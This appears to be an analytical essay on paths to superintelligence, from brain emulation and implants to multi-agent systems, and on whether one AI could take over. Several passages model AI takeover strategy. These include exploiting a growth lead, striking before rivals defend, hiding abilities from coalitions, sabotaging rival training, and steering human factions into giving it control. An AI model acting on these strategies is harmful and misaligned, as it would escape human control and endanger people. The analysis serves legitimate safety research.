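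In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the most thorough recent assessment, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude that the main obstacle to brain emulation is a lack of experimental data rather than of computing power or algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, and without such recordings it is hard to know which details a simulation can leave out. For animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, the researchers think a faithful emulation might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

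A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a whole mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes running for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Human proofreading to correct the mapping software's mistakes would cost another $7–21 billion. The total is roughly $100–300 per neuron.

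*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a wiring map of a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. To stay within those budgets, mapping could cost no more than about $14 per neuron for a mouse and a little over $1 for a human. The summary shows the cost falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. If that happened, a human map would cost about as much as a very large space programme.

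A map at that price would not be enough for a human-level emulation, which would also need the missing information about how each type of neuron behaves and how its connections change. Computing power seems a smaller problem. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (November 2025) describes a simulation of mouse cortex on a supercomputer. The simulation couldn't be a copy of any particular mouse's brain, because nobody has mapped a complete one.

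### Connecting brains to machines and to each other

Brain implants are further along in practical use, though so far they mostly restore lost abilities. Electrodes record neurons in the areas that control movement or speech, and a program learns which patterns go with which intended words. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded attempted speech from a woman with a paralysing disease at 62 words per minute, with about one word in four wrong. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) reached 97.5 percent accuracy with 256 electrodes, at about 32 words per minute.

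Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words per minute. At one bit per letter, 62 words per minute is about 5 bits per second, half the rate of a very good typist. A healthy person would therefore not communicate any faster by replacing a keyboard with these implants. Better decoders will probably close that gap, but whether anything can go much faster depends on whether the brain itself is limited to about 10 bits per second.

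Writing information into the brain is much cruder, and nobody can yet write in a sentence or a skill. Pulses in the area for touch can make a person feel pressure on a particular finger, and pulses in the visual area can produce spots of light. These sensations can be useful, for example to someone controlling a robotic hand.

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) linked three people's brains without surgery. Two senders watched a game similar to Tetris and decided whether a falling block needed to rotate. Each answered by looking at one of two lights flashing at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head then made the receiver see a flash for "rotate" and no flash for "don't rotate". The receiver, who could not see the gap the block had to fill, also chose by looking at one of two flashing lights. The senders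 saw the result and had one chance to correct it.

In the BrainNet experiment, five groups of three people played 16 rounds each and got 81 percent right on average, when guessing would give 50 percent. The software made one sender unreliable by reversing messages so that they were wrong in 10 of the 16 rounds, and the receivers learned to give more weight to the other sender. But even the reliable sender's decisions shared only about a third of a bit of information with the receiver's, when perfect agreement would have been one bit. BrainNet is good evidence that brains can exchange signals through machines, but it is a much worse way to communicate than speaking.

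More ambitious hybrids are still only ideas. Serruya (2015), in *As we may think and be*, imagined people extending their minds with modules of living nerve tissue, each the size of a mouse brain and able to handle routine computer work with little conscious attention. The cultures and organoids of 2026 are early versions of such modules, but connecting one closely enough to a person's brain would require far better ways of sending signals into nerve tissue.

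### Analog and brain-like chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain, typically by sending a signal only when a simulated neuron fires. Many are digital rather than analog, including those in Hala Point, which Intel introduced in 2024 as the largest neuromorphic system in the world. It uses at most 2,600 watts and simulates up to 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips. That is over ten times as many neurons as a mouse has, but the simulated neurons are much simpler than real ones, and nobody has found a way to wire them into anything as capable as a mouse.

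Intel claims more than 15 trillion simple operations per second per watt. Nvidia's specifications put the H100 at about 3 trillion, so Intel's advantage is about fivefold. Both figures are manufacturers' peaks, which real programs seldom reach. Some measurements on actual tasks show larger savings. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (Modha and colleagues, 2023) reports that IBM's NorthPole chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with comparable technology. NorthPole is also fully digital and saves energy by keeping its memory next to its processing circuits.

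Truly analog systems are smaller. In *An analog-AI chip for speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio and colleagues (2023) described a chip with 35 million analog memory cells that could perform up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Five of these chips held a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights and performed nearly as well as the software version. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights. The team had trained the network digitally before copying it onto the chips, so its knowledge was immortal in Hinton's sense. No one has yet built an analog machine that learns a large model on its own hardware.

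These results suggest that brain-like hardware is more likely to take over some of digital AI's work than to produce a separate kind of mind. If an analog chip can run a copied digital model with a fifth of the energy, its owner has little reason to build a different model from scratch.

### Genetic enhancement

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could choose the embryo whose genes predict the highest intelligence. The benefit would be small at present. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points over an average embryo. Better predictions would increase the gain, as would repeated selection over several generations of embryos grown in a laboratory. But a selected child would still need about twenty years to grow up, so one conceived in 2027 might begin original research around 2050.

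### Which kinds would arrive first?

Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a general living-neuron intelligence might arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biological systems are naturally efficient. Developments since then point the other way. OpenAI released ChatGPT within two months of DishBrain's publication, and by late 2026 language models had progressed from answering questions to doing professional work in many fields. Over the same period, neurons in dishes progressed from playing Pong to finding food on a small grid and playing Doom in a demonstration. Digital systems benefit from copying, a huge chip industry and many thousands of researchers, and no other route has a comparable advantage.

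The first superintelligence will therefore very likely be digital. Some people infer that the other kinds would then have no practical purpose. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, because an emulation has to preserve features of the brain that evolved for other reasons, while an AI designer can leave them out. On this view, biological and hybrid superintelligences would exist only if people wanted them for their own sake, perhaps in the hope of becoming more capable without giving up their bodies.

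But a digital superintelligence could also speed up the slower routes. How much it could help depends on what causes the delay.

| Route | Main delay | How much faster AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Proofreading maps and recording live brains | A great deal with proofreading; less with recording |
| Living neurons | Months of growth; no lasting memory | With choosing experiments, but each would still take months |
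| Brain implants | Surgery, safety trials and crude stimulation | With decoding; less with surgery and trials |
| Analog chips | Learning on imperfect hardware | A great deal with design; less with building factories |
| Genetic enhancement | Childhood | Hardly at all, unless it could enhance adults |

Emulation would gain the most from superintelligence, because proofreading, which is intellectual work, accounts for nearly all of the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain. Work with living tissue would be harder to speed up. Zhou and colleagues let their cultures mature for 60 days after placing them on the chips, and faster thinking would not shorten that wait. But a superintelligence could run thousands of experiments at once or simulate some of them, so progress might still be much faster than today.

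Both arguments can be right. Digital superintelligence would make the other kinds easier to build but less necessary for getting work done. Whether they were built would then depend mainly on what the people or machines controlling the resources wanted. The order could change if governments stopped developers from building more capable digital AI for decades, which would give emulation and genetic enhancement time to mature. But governments worried enough to stop one kind of superintelligence might well stop the others too.

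## Would there be many superintelligences, or would one take over?

A single superintelligence that controlled all the resources could decide alone whether to build any other kind. Any others would then exist only with its permission, inside a singleton. Whether the first superintelligence could gain that control depends on how fast its lead grows, how quickly it can turn that lead into power, and whether its rivals unite against it.

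In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) describes what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage as a level of advantage "sufficient for complete world domination". KatjaGrace points out that the copies of one program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still lack this advantage, because different owners might control them and use them for different ends.

### How a small lead could become decisive

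Bostrom's argument for a single winner relies on feedback. How fast a system improves depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving it ("optimization power") and how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Human researchers supply nearly all the effort at first. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his argument, describes a crossover point after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall. He concluded that the rise to superintelligence would probably be fast or moderately fast, but did not rule out a slow one. The summary calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book, and its writer did not think the argument held.

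In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom in which two projects each take nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before the other, it has a strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

The speed of improvement matters even more than the length of the lead. A leader 17 weeks ahead is twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every 17 weeks, but about 131,000 (2¹⁷) times as capable if it doubles every week. The slower rate is closer to recent experience. The research organisation METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every four months since 2024, although task length is only one measure of capability.

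In a guest passage in KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. He argued that a small group with a new technology normally sells it or loses its lead to larger groups. The biggest AI developers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so they would need a much smaller gain. A project with $100 billion would reach the same output by becoming 100 times as productive.

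One reader objected that a project could take over without producing half the world's goods, because it could steal them or defeat the main armies. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm rob everyone else. But he did see a danger if the resources that matter changed suddenly. If AI research capacity went from a small part of the economy to nearly all that counted, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent.

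*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical cases that a leader could win even if AI improved gradually. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, a 17-week lead is worth between 3 and 33 years of industrial progress, and an army with weapons 33 years ahead of its enemy's has a very large advantage. In the review, Kokotajlo says that a key argument in his original post was flawed and offers an improved version. Any such argument faces the difficulty that spying and imitation might speed up too, which would shorten leads.

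A leader could also have a decisive advantage and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world, though it is debatable whether it could have. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. A government would be very unlikely to accept an even chance of destruction for an even chance of ruling the world, but a machine whose only goal was to maximize the total resources it might eventually control could accept that gamble.

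### What happens to a lead over time

A simple equation shows when a lead grows. Let C be a system's capability, measured by how much research it can do, and let it improve at the rate

dC/dt = k Cᵃ

where k is a constant and the exponent a describes the returns to capability. Doubling C multiplies the speed of improvement by 2ᵃ. In Bostrom's terms, a equals 1 if the effort grows in proportion to capability and recalcitrance stays the same. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a is lower, and if it makes the next one easier, a is higher.

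Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader but starts later. Dividing the equation by C gives each system's growth as a proportion of its own capability, which is k times C to the power a − 1. The leader always has the larger C, so when a is above 1, it grows by a higher percentage than the follower and the ratio of their capabilities rises. When a is exactly 1, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays the same. When a is below 1, the follower grows by a higher percentage and the ratio shrinks towards 1.

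The table gives the ratio for a follower that starts 17 weeks late. Each system starts at a capability of 1, and k is set so that capability doubles every 17 weeks when a is 1.

| Value of a | When the follower starts | One year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | No finite value | No finite value |

If a is 2, the leader's capability becomes infinite seven and a half weeks after the follower starts. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but at seven weeks the leader would already be 33 times as capable as the follower.

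The difference between two systems can grow even as their ratio shrinks. When a is ½, the difference grows from 0.8 to 4.5 units over the five years, while the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.1. In some economic models of conflict, the ratio of the two sides' resources determines the likely winner, and in others the difference does. If the difference determines it, a leader could become safer or more dangerous with time even under diminishing returns.

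The equation leaves out how the two systems affect each other. A follower that can copy the leader's discoveries will catch up faster than the table shows, but a leader that buys up the available chips or sabotages its rival's training can stay ahead even if a is well below 1.

### Is a above or below 1?

People who expect many superintelligences to coexist for a long time can point to how slowly developers improve AI now. Training a new large model takes about three to six months, so a 17-week lead is roughly one generation of models. Present models produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second, and adding new chips and power stations takes months or years. Early writers often imagined a much faster process, in which a program would rewrite itself in hours at the full speed of its processor. But some improvements are quicker than training a new model, such as changes to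 the ordinary software that surrounds it, and an AI that learned continuously, as people do, would not have to wait for a new training run.

There are also signs of diminishing returns. A model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, so each time developers multiply the computing by the same factor, the error falls by less. This suggests a value of *a* below 1, but that depends on what one measures, because a small reduction in error could determine whether a model finishes a research project or only nearly finishes it.

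AI developers have held only short leads over one another. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at or near the top of most comparisons for about a year, and since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In 2025, Epoch put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests.

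These short leads show that ideas, staff and money move quickly between developers. They are not good evidence that a is below 1, because the equation describes systems that do their own research, and human researchers did most of the work during this period. A steady lag is not good evidence about a either, because followers who learn by copying might stay three months behind whatever the returns to capability are. And if progress became much faster, the same three months would be a much larger advantage.

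Measurements of how much AI speeds up research ought to be more informative. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the experiment still gives good reason to distrust people's own estimates of their speed-up. Even an accurate speed-up figure would not be enough to calculate *a*, which depends on how the speed of progress changes as capability rises. If a model with twice the research capacity made progress only 1.5 times as fast, *a* would be about 0.6, and if it made progress three times as fast, *a* would be about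 1.6.

The best long record comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping chip density doubling every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but over forty years that pace raised density about a million times. If the number of researchers had risen in proportion to density, progress would have accelerated. Assuming that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, these figures imply an a of about 1.8.

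Ideas can become much harder to find while a remains above 1, as long as the results of research also increase the number of researchers. AI researchers might multiply when chips improve, unlike human researchers. But the figure of 1.8 is probably too high for AI, because research also needs experiments and factories, which improve more slowly than the number of researchers could grow. We don't know the value of a for a system past the crossover. It could start above 1, when there are many easy improvements to make, and fall below 1 later.

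### Can the leader strike before its rivals can defend themselves?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave growth aside and compare three lengths of time. Let L be how far the second AI lags behind the first, A how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, and D how long it needs to prepare a defence. They assume that a successful attack disables the rival for good and that a completed defence always works. The leader then wins if

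A < L + D

If the lag is 17 weeks, a 10-week attack succeeds however quick the defence is, while a 20-week attack succeeds only if the defence takes more than 3 weeks.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the average lag is 60, the attack time is 6 and the defence time is 3, and a single winner is almost certain. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent. They tentatively expect both the lag and the defence time to be longer than the attack time, either of which is enough for the leader to win.

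They base part of this expectation on computer security. If a system has 100 security holes and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that they find different ones, so the attack succeeds. If the defender instead finds and repairs 95 of the holes, an attacker who finds one has only a 5 percent chance that it is still open. Heavy spending on security therefore tends to help the defender, and superintelligences would presumably spend heavily.

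The time an AI takes to develop once it exists appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore disagree with Bostrom, who thought an accelerating takeoff would favour the leader. I don't think this disagreement matters much.

The cancellation follows from assuming that every attack takes a fixed time, but a leader 131,000 times as capable as its rival could surely attack sooner.

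Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the AIs choose what to do. A leader will usually attack if victory is worth far more to it than peace and failure would do it little harm. It becomes more cautious if a failed attack would bring retaliation or the loss of valuable trade, or if it can't tell whether it is the leader. An AI that might be second has good reason to work on its defences first. Additional rivals also discourage attack, because the leader has to defeat every one of them. If it had a 90 percent chance against each of ten rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating all ten would be only 35 percent. But rivals running the same software could share a security hole, and ten of them might then be no harder to defeat than one.

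### Coalitions against the leader

A leader twice as capable as any rival can beat each of them separately and still lose to three of them together, if their strengths add up. In multiplayer strategy games, an early lead would normally grow, since more land brings more soldiers, who capture more land, but the other players anticipate this and join forces. Long games often settle into two coalitions of about equal strength.

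European states did something similar against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. The first five coalitions lost, and the sixth forced Napoleon to abdicate in 1814, 22 years after the wars began. This is encouraging for coalitions in general, but much less so for coalitions against a fast-growing AI. If the AI's capability doubled every 17 weeks, it would double about 67 times in 22 years, and a coalition that needed six attempts would be unlikely to get that many.

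A coalition also has to know who the leader is. A superintelligence that hid its abilities might be far ahead before anyone thought of opposing it. The leader could offer one member a better deal than the coalition does, or attack the members one at a time before they agreed on a plan. Each member would prefer that the others do the fighting. Adding up the members' strengths may not make sense if the leader's intelligence is better in quality, because some tasks are beyond any number of weaker minds.

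In the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, Spain's local allies in effect formed a coalition against the strongest power they could see, and a newcomer they had underestimated took over. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary, one reader cites the conquests as cases where a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others reply that disease killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local people joined the Spanish, mistakenly expecting to do well afterwards. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could win in the same way, by advising one side in a war between human factions and ending up in control.

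Several superintelligences are most likely to coexist for a long time if they arrive close together, can observe each other and grow slowly enough to negotiate. If one system took the lead in secret and doubled every week, the others would probably form a coalition too late to stop it.

### Later chances for a single winner

A world that starts with many superintelligences could still end with one. A system that grows slightly faster than the others could pull far ahead without any single decisive event. If two systems start equally capable, and one doubles its capability every 16 weeks while the other takes 17, the first will be nearly four times as capable after ten years. Human companies and empires tend to lose such advantages as they grow, because their members pursue their own interests and communicate slowly. An organisation of AI copies with the same goals might suffer much less from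 these problems.

The rivals might also unite by agreement. In his paper on the singleton, Bostrom wrote that intelligent life originating on Earth would probably form one eventually. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. He also thought a catastrophe could increase support for a common authority, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. The trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, since neither organisation came close to ruling the world. Superintelligences might find agreement easier if they could verify each other's promises or merge their goals. In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes, Bostrom added that a second technological transition could end a balance of power, for example if one group in a world of brain emulations built a much more capable AI.

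Expansion into space could make a lead permanent. Distance probably favours defenders, because an attacker has to carry its forces across light-years while the defender can use the resources of a whole star system. Whoever settled a region first might therefore keep it.

A short head start would matter surprisingly little in such a race. Suppose a leader sends out self-copying probes at half the speed of light, and a rival launches 17 weeks later at 51 percent of the speed of light. The rival catches up after about 16 years, some 8 light-years from Earth. The leader gets the nearest stars and the rival arrives first everywhere beyond them, in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across. (This ignores stops to build new probes, which would favour whoever builds faster.)

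The leader would gain far more by preventing its rivals from launching probes. Controlling most of the Sun's energy might be enough to stop them, and they could otherwise continue to live and trade on Earth. But the ban would have to last until the leader's own colonies could defend themselves, which would take perhaps thousands of years for nearby stars and millions for distant galaxies. A single escaped probe could found a rival civilisation. Winning the race would not guarantee a singleton either, because signals would take so long to travel that the leader's colonies would have to govern themselves.

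### Would one or many be safer for people?

A multipolar world may arise unintentionally or, as *Superintelligence 17* notes, because people arrange it for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour such a world. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all others, the winner has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If many AIs survive, about 10 percent of them will be aligned and can speak up for human interests. Humanity might also be useful to a coalition that includes unaligned AIs, as small states are in international politics.

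Whether many AIs are safer than a single winner depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect people. If each AI independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 is aligned. If one is enough, many AIs are much safer than a single winner. But if people need a majority to be aligned, the chance with 20 AIs is less than one in a million, and a single winner is safer. The AIs also might not be independent. If developers all use the same training methods, one mistake could make every AI unaligned, however many there are.

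Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that a long war between superintelligences could kill people who had no part in it. If such wars were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer. Competition might also erode good values in AIs that started with them, and a singleton could prevent that.

One argument for having many superintelligences is that such a world can correct its mistakes. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton likely, also warns that it would make everything depend on a single decision-maker. When a country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it and reformers can point to a better example, none of which is possible in a bad singleton. Developers learned to make language models more cooperative largely by releasing imperfect ones and fixing what went wrong. People could learn from a flawed first superintelligence in the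 same way if it were one of many, but not if it took over, because they would have no chance to build another.

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Well-behaved systems can contain a dangerous one when defence is easy, much as societies contain criminals. But if attack is easy, people might not survive the first serious failure. The balance between attack and defence may therefore matter more for human safety than the number of superintelligences.

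The same balance complicates efforts to make AI safe. Better computer security and closer monitoring make it harder for a dangerous AI to take over, but also harder for a benevolent one to stop its dangerous rivals. Close races reduce the leader's chance of winning outright, but leave every developer less time for safety work. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that one of their own proposals, having more AI projects, would make a single winner less likely but would also make it harder for humanity to detect dangerous systems or decide not to build them. They are more confident about tools that would protect AIs from each other and people from AIs by automatically finding and repairing security holes.

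## Can many lesser systems together amount to a superintelligence?

A group of systems, none superintelligent alone, could together form what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. A new superintelligence could therefore appear without anyone building a more capable machine, by connecting existing machines better. Whether this could happen depends on how much the members gain from working together and how much they lose to shared mistakes and the effort of coordinating.

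### How a group can outdo its members

A group can divide a job and give each part to the member who does it best. The time this saves depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If a share s of the work is sequential and N equally fast members divide the rest, the group finishes sooner by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Work that must be done in sequence limits how much a group can speed up a task by adding members, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. If only 1 percent of the work is sequential, 10,000 members finish about 99 times as fast as one, and no number of members could finish more than 100 times as fast.

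Groups can also be more accurate than their members, because independent errors partly cancel. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates, so averaging 100 independent estimates reduces it to a tenth. Similarly, if 101 voters each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but this falls to about 2 percent if each voter has only a 40 percent chance.

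Searching in parallel helps most when the searchers share what they find. Suppose a proof needs two insights, and each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each of them. Each member then has a one-in-a-million chance of finding both, so 10,000 members who never communicate have only a 1 percent chance that any of them completes the proof. If they share their findings, the chance rises above 99.9 percent, because the two insights can come from different members. This assumes that the members recognise an insight when they see one.

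Prices let a group coordinate without sharing reasons. When a copper mine closes, the price of copper rises, and buyers who have never heard of the mine use less. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that this lets an economy use knowledge that no single person has. AI agents could allocate computing time the same way. An agent whose task is worth $3 would wait when the price was $5, without needing to know who else wanted the computer or why.

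### Copies share their mistakes

Copies of one model have the same training and therefore tend to make the same errors. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If all members are equally accurate, averaging N answers is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. The table gives this number for two sizes of group.

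| Correlation between errors | Worth of 100 members | Worth of 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Even a small correlation between members' errors removes most of the benefit of a large group, and models from different companies are not very independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models also tended to have more similar errors.

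A different kind of mind can therefore help a group even if it is less accurate. Suppose 10,000 digital copies have errors with a correlation of 0.5, and the group adds one independent mind whose typical error is twice as large as a copy's. With the best weighting, adding that mind reduces the group's average squared error by about 11 percent, while adding another 10,000 copies would reduce it by less than 0.01 percent. A digital collective might therefore value biological or hybrid members, provided their errors were independent and they could answer in time.

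Correlation between copies does less harm in a search. Copies that share a blind spot will all miss the same ideas, but they can still divide the rest of the search among themselves.

### Services, patchworks and shared beliefs

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed that superintelligent abilities would come from many AI services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. A request for a new drug might pass through services that search the literature, design molecules, plan trials and check one another's work. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could improve rapidly without any program that rewrites itself or pursues long-term aims. Critics replied that customers would want general agents, which need less supervision and can carry knowledge from one task to another. By 2026 the best-selling systems were general models. Many services that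 appear separate are now the same model with different instructions. This makes Drexler's division of labour easy to arrange, but it also means the services share errors.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and passes the work to three others, which search for news and company filings, extract the figures and run the analysis. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

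The case for a patchwork is partly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, narrower agents and software to direct work to the right one. Shared communication standards let agents find and use each other's skills. Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability could accumulate gradually, or appear suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for distributing tasks. The patchwork could also include people, and would still count in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs.

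Their argument depends on individual agents having large gaps in their abilities. In December 2025 they could point out that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. By May 2026, METR put the best model's at 16 hours or more. As single agents become more general, a patchwork has fewer gaps to fill, and it might reach AGI only shortly before a single agent did. But the step that matters for superintelligence comes afterwards, when the same methods could combine AGI-level agents into something more capable.

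Evans and colleagues expect groups to remain important at every level of ability. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They also describe how an AI agent could go further than any human organisation by copying itself when faced with a hard problem, giving each copy a different part and combining the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same, and each group of copies would dissolve when it had finished.

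An AI system could start and stop thousands of trained copies of itself within a minute, while a human organisation cannot hire and dismiss trained staff that quickly. But the copies would begin with the same knowledge and misconceptions, unlike the people whose disagreements Evans and colleagues consider productive.

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) propose a network of people and machines that share their beliefs and how certain they are of each one. Under their framework, active inference, an intelligent system gathers evidence for its internal model of the world and acts to reduce its uncertainty. One of their examples is a person in a dark room who feels a tail, then legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant.

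Several people could reach that conclusion sooner. Suppose the odds of an elephant start at 1 to 1,000, and six people each feel something that is five times as likely if there is an elephant as if there isn't. One person's evidence raises the probability only to about 0.5 percent. If the six pieces of evidence are independent, combining them multiplies the odds by 5⁶, or 15,625, and raises the probability to 94 percent. But if all six people touched the same leg, multiplying the odds by five for each of them would make the group far too confident.

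Friston and colleagues want the members of a group to remain different. They argue that a group needs variety to represent a varied world, but that sharing beliefs makes its members more alike, so it has to balance variety and sharing. They argue from general principles, and most of them work for VERSES, a company that develops AI on this basis. Most AI agents in 2026 write to each other in ordinary language, which people can read but which conveys exact probabilities poorly.

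### One agent or many?

Some of the best evidence that groups have an advantage comes from inside a single system. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found that the working of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often resembles a conversation between different voices that ask questions, object and settle their differences. To test whether this helps, they strengthened an internal signal associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target rose from about 27 to 55 percent. Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, add that models become more conversational when developers reward them only for correct answers.

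The experiment is good evidence that a conversational style improves reasoning in these models. It is weaker evidence for building groups of models, because one set of weights produces all the voices. If one model can simulate a debate, it may get some of the benefits of a group on its own.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams across 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving every arrangement the same tools and the same limit on how much text it could generate. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide among agents, teams with a central coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Coordination used up much of the text allowance, and passing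 the work between agents broke up the reasoning.

Team structure also affected how mistakes spread. Compared with a single agent, errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked without checking each other, but only about 4-fold when a coordinator reviewed their work. Teams brought little benefit, or did harm, once a single agent could already complete about 45 percent of the tasks. This counts against using teams for work that one agent does well, but leaves open whether they would help with problems that no single agent can yet solve.

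A fixed computing budget also removes a group's simplest advantage, which is that it can use more computing. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a lead model with several assistants did 90 percent better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research tasks. But such a system used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, compared with 4 times for a single agent. On a separate test of web research, the amount of text used explained 80 percent of the differences in performance by itself. Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore come from more computing.

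*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated attempts can solve many more problems without any teamwork. One model fixed 16 percent of a set of software faults at the first attempt, and with 250 attempts it found a correct fix for 56 percent. Automatic tests identified the correct fixes. On mathematics problems without such tests, the model's most common answer was used instead, and attempts beyond the first few hundred did not make it more accurate. A large group may therefore need a reliable way to check its answers as much as it needs more members.

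### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics is unusual in having such a check. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer verify every step. In September 2026, OpenAI used a very large group of agents to work on whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000.

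According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once. It arrived at a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite about 88 hours after the first agents started. Ten thousand agents running for that long would add up to about a century of agent time. The agents working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion word fragments, or roughly 48,000 fragments for every message. This suggests that they mostly worked separately and reported to each other occasionally.

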